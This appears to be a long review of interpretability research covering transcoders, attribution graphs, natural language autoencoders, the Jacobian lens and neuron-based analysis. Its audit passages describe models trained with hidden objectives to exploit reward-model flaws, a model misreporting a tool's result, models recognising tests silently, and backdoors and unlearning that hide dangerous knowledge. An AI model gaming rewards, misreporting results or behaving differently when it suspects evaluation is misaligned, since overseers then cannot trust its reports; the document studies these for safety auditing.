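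The joint report adds that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate latents. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas the graphs show lookup latents for particular combinations of digits. Both descriptions may be partly right, since the latents resemble high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. But someone who saw only the graphs would miss the simpler pattern.

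### The right output by another route

A transcoder that accurately reproduces an MLP layer's output may still compute it differently. Olah (2025) demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with a layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. The layer handles each number separately, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly this method.

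Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a latent for this list as a whole, although the layer itself processes the list like any other. Training for sparsity favors this because one active latent replaces three.

To see why this is a problem, consider only the first three numbers, and suppose the new latent has the activation

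ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

and adds that amount to each of the three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), the activation is 1 and the output is correct. If the first number falls to 0.5, the correct output is (0.5, 1, 1), but this latent produces (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph for the original list would also wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs.

As a possible fix, Olah added a penalty for differences between how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the input. The penalty removed the memorising latent but left some others slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where superposition also affects these responses.

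CLTs can also skip steps, as the Copenhagen example suggested. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post, shows that a CLT can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections in a small model whose true circuits are known. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin in Haiku's graph could be partly an artefact of this kind. The evidence for the intermediate Texas step is stronger, because the swap with California tested it in Haiku itself.

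### Comparison with the circuit for indirect objects

It took a whole research project to find the IOI circuit, which performs a single task, choosing between two names. In circuit tracing, much of the work goes into training a CLT, which takes a lot of compute. Researchers can then produce a graph for any prompt without first guessing what the model does. The graphs also cover the MLP layers, which the IOI circuit left unexplained.

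The IOI circuit is more general within its task than the original attribution graphs, since it describes what the attention heads do for many sentences and names. It also explains where the heads attend, which those graphs do not.

The evidence for the IOI circuit is stronger too. Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by itself and searched for what it left out. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of an answer their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting latents, such as those that detect a maths problem. They tested selected connections, often with unnaturally strong interventions. The California swap is convincing evidence for one step, but it doesn't show that the rest of the diagram is complete.

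### Replications and automatic reading

Several groups have reproduced the method on open models. According to their joint report, the graphs generally made sense and confirmed many of the original findings. The mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku because the models were smaller, and error nodes still often hid the important circuits. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the report.

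Training has also become easier for outside researchers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes an open library that trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours, using eight H100 GPUs. Its graphs for this model and GPT-2 had replacement scores of about 0.8.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applied transcoders to models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues reported 50% for their 18-layer model, but they tested it only on harder tokens, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

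Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping of latents by giving a language model the latents' descriptions and asking it to form groups. These groups were as interpretable as those made by people on automated tests. The procedure found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one.

Patel and colleagues also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out those worth a person's attention. This screening could save many hours of reading, but a well-labelled group can still misrepresent what the original model does.

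*ADAG* (2026) groups components by their patterns of attribution instead, then uses a language model to describe the groups and check the descriptions.

### Attribution graphs in audits

Lindsey and colleagues also studied the Claude model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. One latent represented these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of them when the conversation format was removed. After writing a poem, the model often added an unrequested verse about it, which one of the flawed reward models supposedly preferred. Suppressing this latent and related ones reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. However, the team already knew about this hidden objective. They warned that their method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

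Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the use of attribution graphs in an audit of a new model. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and Opus told the user that the tool had returned 491. Latents related to deception were active, so the auditors wondered whether Opus was misleading the user on purpose. The graph suggested that it wasn't, because Opus had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool, and attended back to that answer when it replied. But the deception latents became active after Opus wrote "491", which suggests that it then registered the statement as false.

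In another case, Opus repeatedly calculated during training that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48, which had mistakenly been rewarded as the correct answer. The graph traced "48" to a latent that promoted that number and was already active while Opus read the problem. This supports the explanation that Opus had memorised the wrong answer, although Anthropic reports no intervention to test either graph.

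## Describing activations in plain language

An attribution graph can take hours to read and covers only one prompt. Auditors often have a narrower question, such as whether a model represents a conversation as a test when it replies. Starting in 2024, researchers developed tools for answering such questions in words without tracing the whole computation.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

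Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to interpret activations. Researchers save an activation from one run and patch it into a second run, whose prompt leads the model to describe the activation's content. Suppose the second prompt is "Einstein: a physicist. Kenya: a country in Africa. X:". If researchers replace the activation at "X" with one from the end of "the Eiffel Tower", the model might continue with "a landmark in Paris".

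This needs no training, but models can describe activations only some of the time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training a model for the task works much better. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues (2024), trains a model on examples that each contain an activation, a question and the right answer. In one example, a user has asked an assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the answer is that it presents such paradoxes.

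The researchers know this answer because the instruction is in the conversation. Nobody knows in general what an activation contains, so researchers can only write training examples about properties they have set up or can read from the text. For everything else, they have to hope that the trained model generalises.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested how far such models generalise. They trained these "activation oracles" on more varied data, adding classification tasks and the prediction of text around an activation, where the text itself provides the answers. Each addition improved the results. In one test, they applied an oracle to a model that had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the word, "tree".

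*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how a correct answer can still mislead. In a problem called text inversion, an oracle reconstructs the text around an activation and answers from that text. If the hints in a game of Taboo mention leaves and branches, an oracle that recovers those words could guess "tree" whether or not the activation represents it. The paper improves the training recipe with better conversations, text that the target model generated, and activations from several layers and positions. According to the paper, larger gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

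An oracle's answer can also be a guess based on the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built it from two language models:

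1. The verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace that token's initial vector with the activation h, multiplied by a constant, and the verbaliser writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only the description. A learned matrix and offset then turn its activation at the last token into a rebuilt version of h.

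Training lowers the average reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser can't learn this way because no gradient passes back through the choice of a word. The team therefore trained it with reinforcement learning, using the negative of the reconstruction error as the reward. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. If their errors are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely.

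The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to make sense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The team now starts with a warm-up stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that break off at a random point and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. A penalty in the later stage discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from this style.

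The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, the score rose from 83% to 86%.

### A reply in Russian

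Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The team examined five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly named the language of the coming reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

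The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a non-native English speaker and fixated on what it supposed was the user's first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they then found such examples. Because the guess could easily have been wrong, finding them is good evidence that the descriptions had picked up something real. This would also have been hard to find with an activation oracle, because nobody had a reason to ask it about Russian.

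### Editing a description to change a rhyme

The reconstructor can turn an edited description into a steering vector. The team tried this on the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit, for which circuit tracing had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing its rhyme in advance. In Opus 4.6, the NLA's description of the line break before the second line also mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a vector Δ. They then changed the model's activation at the line break:

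new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At sufficient strength, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstructor's output, instead of adding a vector, had no effect on Opus. It did work consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

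A vector made from text about mice might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". To avoid this problem, another experiment asked Opus for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers led to a penalty, the resulting vector increased odd answers more than a random vector did. The edit mentioned no specific number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

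### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. Human teams had audited the same model in 2025. It had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, and had then learned to exploit 47 of them. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. The agent succeeded only if it showed that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

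Agents with an NLA sometimes succeeded without any access to the training data. The team had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the invented documents, although the NLA's training text did not include them. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a flaw in a reward model.

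NLAs added nothing when agents could search the documents the model had read in its first stage of training, and those agents did well by searching alone. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. The choice of layer mattered too, because explanations from an NLA two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

### False statements in the descriptions

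NLAs often confabulate, meaning they make false claims about the text. To measure this, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary text and judge each one. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description got the subject right but also mentioned a specific chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general subject were right more often than names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so a higher FVE did not make individual claims more trustworthy.

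Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to tell whether any single claim was true. These checks covered only claims about the text, and nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" in the same way.

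NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens to describe one activation, so the team considers it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a much simpler tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, but it first estimates and applies the change that later layers would make to the activation's coordinates.

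The estimate uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of one vector changes when each coordinate of another rises slightly. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The lens is then

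J-lens(h) = Norm(J_ℓ h) × W_U

where W_U is the model's output matrix. Without J_ℓ, this is the logit lens.

Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" along (1, 0), the later layers turn this into (0, 1), and W_U reads the score for "spider" from the second coordinate. For the activation (1, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. With

J_ℓ = [0 −1; 1 0]

the J-lens first turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and gives a score of 1.

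Averaging over many prompts matters because an activation's effect on one prompt depends on how the model uses it there. The average keeps what the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across contexts. The tuned lens also corrects for changes between layers, but it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step that researchers want to see.

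### Reading "spider" and writing "ant"

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model used this intermediate step, the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the two directions that the lens associates with "spider" and "ant". For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" would now have 3 of "ant" and none of "spider". They left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

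Across 50 prompts with a known intermediate step, such swaps put the expected new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer. This is evidence against the objection that the "ant" direction might already contain some "6".

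A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. The researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens at similar rates in both cases.

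The paper compares these word-related directions to a global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small part of the brain's activity available to many processes at once. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary on the comparison. The lens is useful whether or not the analogy holds, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

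### One word at a time

Each direction in the J-lens corresponds to a single token. An activation about the Golden Gate Bridge may therefore show up only as "Golden" or "bridge", and a reader has to guess the rest. The paper includes extensions for longer phrases, but the basic lens has no entry for a concept without a one-token name. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switch to the model's prediction of the next token. In the layers between, a combination of a few J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

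Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement called the J++ lens. The original average gives every position equal weight, including some whose gradients are very noisy. The J++ lens sorts a layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad ones. It also filters out spurious tokens and uses a different method of passing gradients backwards, taken from another variant called the R-lens. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly. In preliminary tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but its output is still a list of tokens.

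### What shows that a description is true

The FVE of an NLA shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not whether that information is in the meaning of the words. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

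A harder problem is that the verbaliser, itself a capable language model, could infer something from an activation that the original model never worked out. No known test separates such an inference from a readout. The J-lens has much less room for invention because it multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix. If "spider" ranks first, the activation points in a direction that tends to promote "spider". The uncertainty is then in how a person interprets the word. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared in the lens in 82% of trials. They tentatively read this as the model registering its failure, but acknowledged that the instruction alone might have caused it.

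For the model with the hidden objective, the J-lens listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of replies, even on neutral prompts. Neither word appeared for a normal model. An auditor would still have to work out how the words were connected. The NLA's text could state the connection and name the study, but it might also contain false details.

Both teams also looked for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The rate of aware responses was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested raised or lowered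 the rate, as expected if the descriptions track that representation. However, the rate does not measure how strongly a model suspects a test. On one evaluation it was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned the test, probably because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage.

With the J-lens, the corresponding words were "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for such words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. This is more direct evidence than the NLA counts, because it links the readout to the model's behaviour. NLAs allow similar tests through edited descriptions, but the effect of each edit also depends on how well the reconstructor works. For now, NLAs seem better for suggesting what to look for, and the J-lens for checking a suspicion that can be expressed in one word.

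### Two laboratories change their priorities

Researchers turned to such tools partly because of a decision about what interpretability is for. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which had already scaled back its basic research on SAEs, announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposed working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and choosing those where interpretability researchers have an advantage. Its motivating example was Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being evaluated. This kind of steering requires a suitable direction, but not an understanding of the circuits behind it. In a talk the day after the announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also argued for judging methods on today's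 models using proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. The team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully, but it now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is a series of incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computers. Investigators want to know what a model represented when it acted, and a readout from that moment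 can help answer that question much sooner than a complete circuit can.

### The case for continued reverse engineering

Descriptions of an activation leave out how the model computed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by the method taught in school, but its attribution graph showed a different method, so a model's fluent account of its process may be wrong even when its answer is right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs can't reveal an algorithm, or even which part of an activation led to a given statement. When they studied why Opus 4.6 had reported 491 instead of a tool's 492, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and they used attribution graphs to check this.

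A model may also be unable to express some information in words. If it has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, it may be unable to describe that trigger even when other methods can detect it. A description that doesn't mention a danger is therefore weak evidence that there is none, especially since the NLA two thirds of the way through the audited model missed the central idea altogether.

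The choice between the two programmes also depends on how hard reverse engineering is. Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on studying networks directly because they mistakenly thought the neurons were too tangled to understand. If Cammarata is right, AI agents could now run the necessary experiments on neurons and circuits at a scale that was out of reach in 2020. The new readouts can also help with that work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used the J-lens to see which words individual neurons promote, and relied partly on the results to choose neurons for detecting harmful text and steering models.

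## The return to the network's own neurons and weights

Every finding from an SAE or a transcoder depends on how well that second network matches the original. Starting in late 2025, several groups argued that researchers could often do without the second network, mostly by going back to the MLP neurons.

### Circuits made of neurons

In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons needed many more units than circuits made of SAE latents. But they treated the coordinates of each MLP layer's output as neurons, and this output belongs to the residual stream and has no privileged basis. In work first published by the research group Transluce in November 2025, Arora and colleagues instead used the activations straight after the nonlinearity. With this change and a better gradient-based estimate of each neuron's contribution, their neuron circuits were as sparse as circuits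 made of SAE latents.

About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb in a grammar test. The team also studied prompts like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Small groups of neurons carried out steps such as identifying the state from the city, and steering those neurons changed the answer. Anthropic had found the same kind of step in Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, but had to train a CLT first. Both tasks are narrow, however, and a sparse circuit for one task doesn't show that most of a model's neurons are readable.

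### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, who studied neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, made that broader claim in October 2026 in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". The essay argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, starting with two InceptionV1 examples that Cammarata had helped publish.

One is the neuron that responds to cats and cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both. The 2020 paper had considered and rejected a shared property of this kind. A direct test would be to check whether the same earlier-layer detectors drive the neuron's response to both cats and cars.

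The other is the car circuit, in which the output of a car detector spread over many dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and assumed that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data stayed the same, but 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were now easy to interpret.

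Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing more unrelated features. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one had several for particular kinds. This is good evidence against superposition as the cause of the mixed-up neurons in InceptionV1, because networks that combine unrelated features when they run out of neurons should do so most when they are small. However, the evidence relies on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

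When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, the deep layers came out messy again. During training, the least readable neurons had come to respond to subjects close to those they already detected. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, as in the neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself". If each meaning grew out of an earlier one, a researcher can follow the steps, whereas if a network combines features arbitrarily, as in superposition, knowing one thing that a neuron responds to reveals nothing about the others. But people can invent a path between almost any two subjects after the fact, so watching neurons change during training is much better evidence than a plausible story about a finished one.

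However, the recent paper *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image network AlexNet gave less complete explanations than principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were also harder to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result doesn't contradict Cammarata's claim about improved architectures, but it is evidence against treating neurons as the natural units of every network.

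### Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B

In many current language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream vector x and multiplies them after passing one through a nonlinearity:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g · x is 3, the gate's value is about 2.9. The activation is then about 5.7 if u · x is 2 and about −5.7 if u · x is −2. If g · x is −4, the gate is almost closed and the activation is close to zero either way.

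If w is the neuron's output vector, a negative activation adds a multiple of −w to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations can occur on different inputs and promote different words, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, gave similar results.

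These percentages depend on the threshold below which the auditor ignores an activation. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated functions, until Cammarata noticed that it was often predicting the word "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Counting poles also makes the model look easier to interpret, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for positive activations and one for negative, counts as two clean units. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and included a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

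### Predicting when a neuron is active

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small blocks of neurons called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The team first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each run. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

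They then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were still polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one of the team's several tests of these descriptions, a language model given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but it only had to distinguish activating passages from random text. In such a test, a description of a neuron for days of the week only has to separate passages about days from other passages. The GPT-4 descriptions that Huang and colleagues examined in 2023 failed a harder test that used closely related inputs,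 such as "Wednesday" and "Thursday".

A judge that is 95% accurate can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong about 5% of those passages and 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 4,995.

To test simulation, the team ablated a neuron and then put back activations that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reduced the error caused by ablation by 73% as much as perfect predictions would have. Bills and colleagues had scored GPT-4's simulations by correlation, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. One advantage of the newer measure is that it gives the most weight to simulation errors that affect the model's output.

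The agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do with a wrong description, but one that is too narrow could still work.

### How many neurons a token needs

The 92.2% figure comes from a single model and leaves out the shared expert, a block of neurons the model uses on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in error.

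inneratom-ai ran the test on 23 open models, allowing the error to rise by 2.9% in each. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose in every family of dense models, which are those without experts:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
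|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only a few hundred latents per token, but it missed part of what the MLP layers compute. Arora and colleagues found that a hundred neurons may be enough to explain one answer, but accounting for nearly everything a model does on one token takes hundreds of thousands of neurons.

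The router may also make neurons in experts look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied may behave differently, because its router depends less on which token it is given.

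### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used what neurons contribute to the output to answer three objections to studying them. The first objection is that one neuron may be active on unrelated inputs. For example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron did not mention the name.

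Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read the neurons' output vectors. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The result is narrow because a neuron's inputs need not have anything else in common. The J-lens could also miss a second concept that has no one-word name.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This weakens another objection, that a direction may change meaning from one layer to the next. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in different layers more easily than the problems with the logit lens had suggested.

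The last objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can see from them how the model recalls the fact, even if changing a single neuron won't remove it.

### Neurons as detectors and controls

In a second post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. An agent running on Claude, or a simple search, picked neurons using their descriptions, the texts that activate them most, and the words they promote. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still, as they had in comparisons with SAE latents. Neurons are therefore most useful as detectors when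 no labelled examples are available yet.

Neurons did better at steering. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and it didn't require preparing a dictionary or examples.

Neurons also make it easier to see what finetuning has changed, because a finetuned model has the same neurons as the original and an auditor can compare them one by one. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had learned hidden behaviours, including backdoors, and found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

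They then studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In some cases, the mechanism resembled a backdoor that detects the forbidden subject and blocks the answer. An ordinary knowledge test would not reveal this, because the model gives wrong answers whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

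### The critics

Cammarata's essay drew much wider attention than most interpretability research, and some readers called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* also lists objections from MIT Technology Review's article. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

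Potts made the objection before Tigges and colleagues published their results, which answer part of it. Measurements now support the claim that neurons have short, testable descriptions, although most of them come from one model and from the company where Cammarata works. The results don't answer Hilton's objection. Someone could label 90% of a model's neurons and still explain very little of its behaviour, because a label such as "Colorado" doesn't specify a neuron's exact activation or explain what the model does when thousands of neurons are active together.

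Cammarata accepts part of this criticism, telling MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

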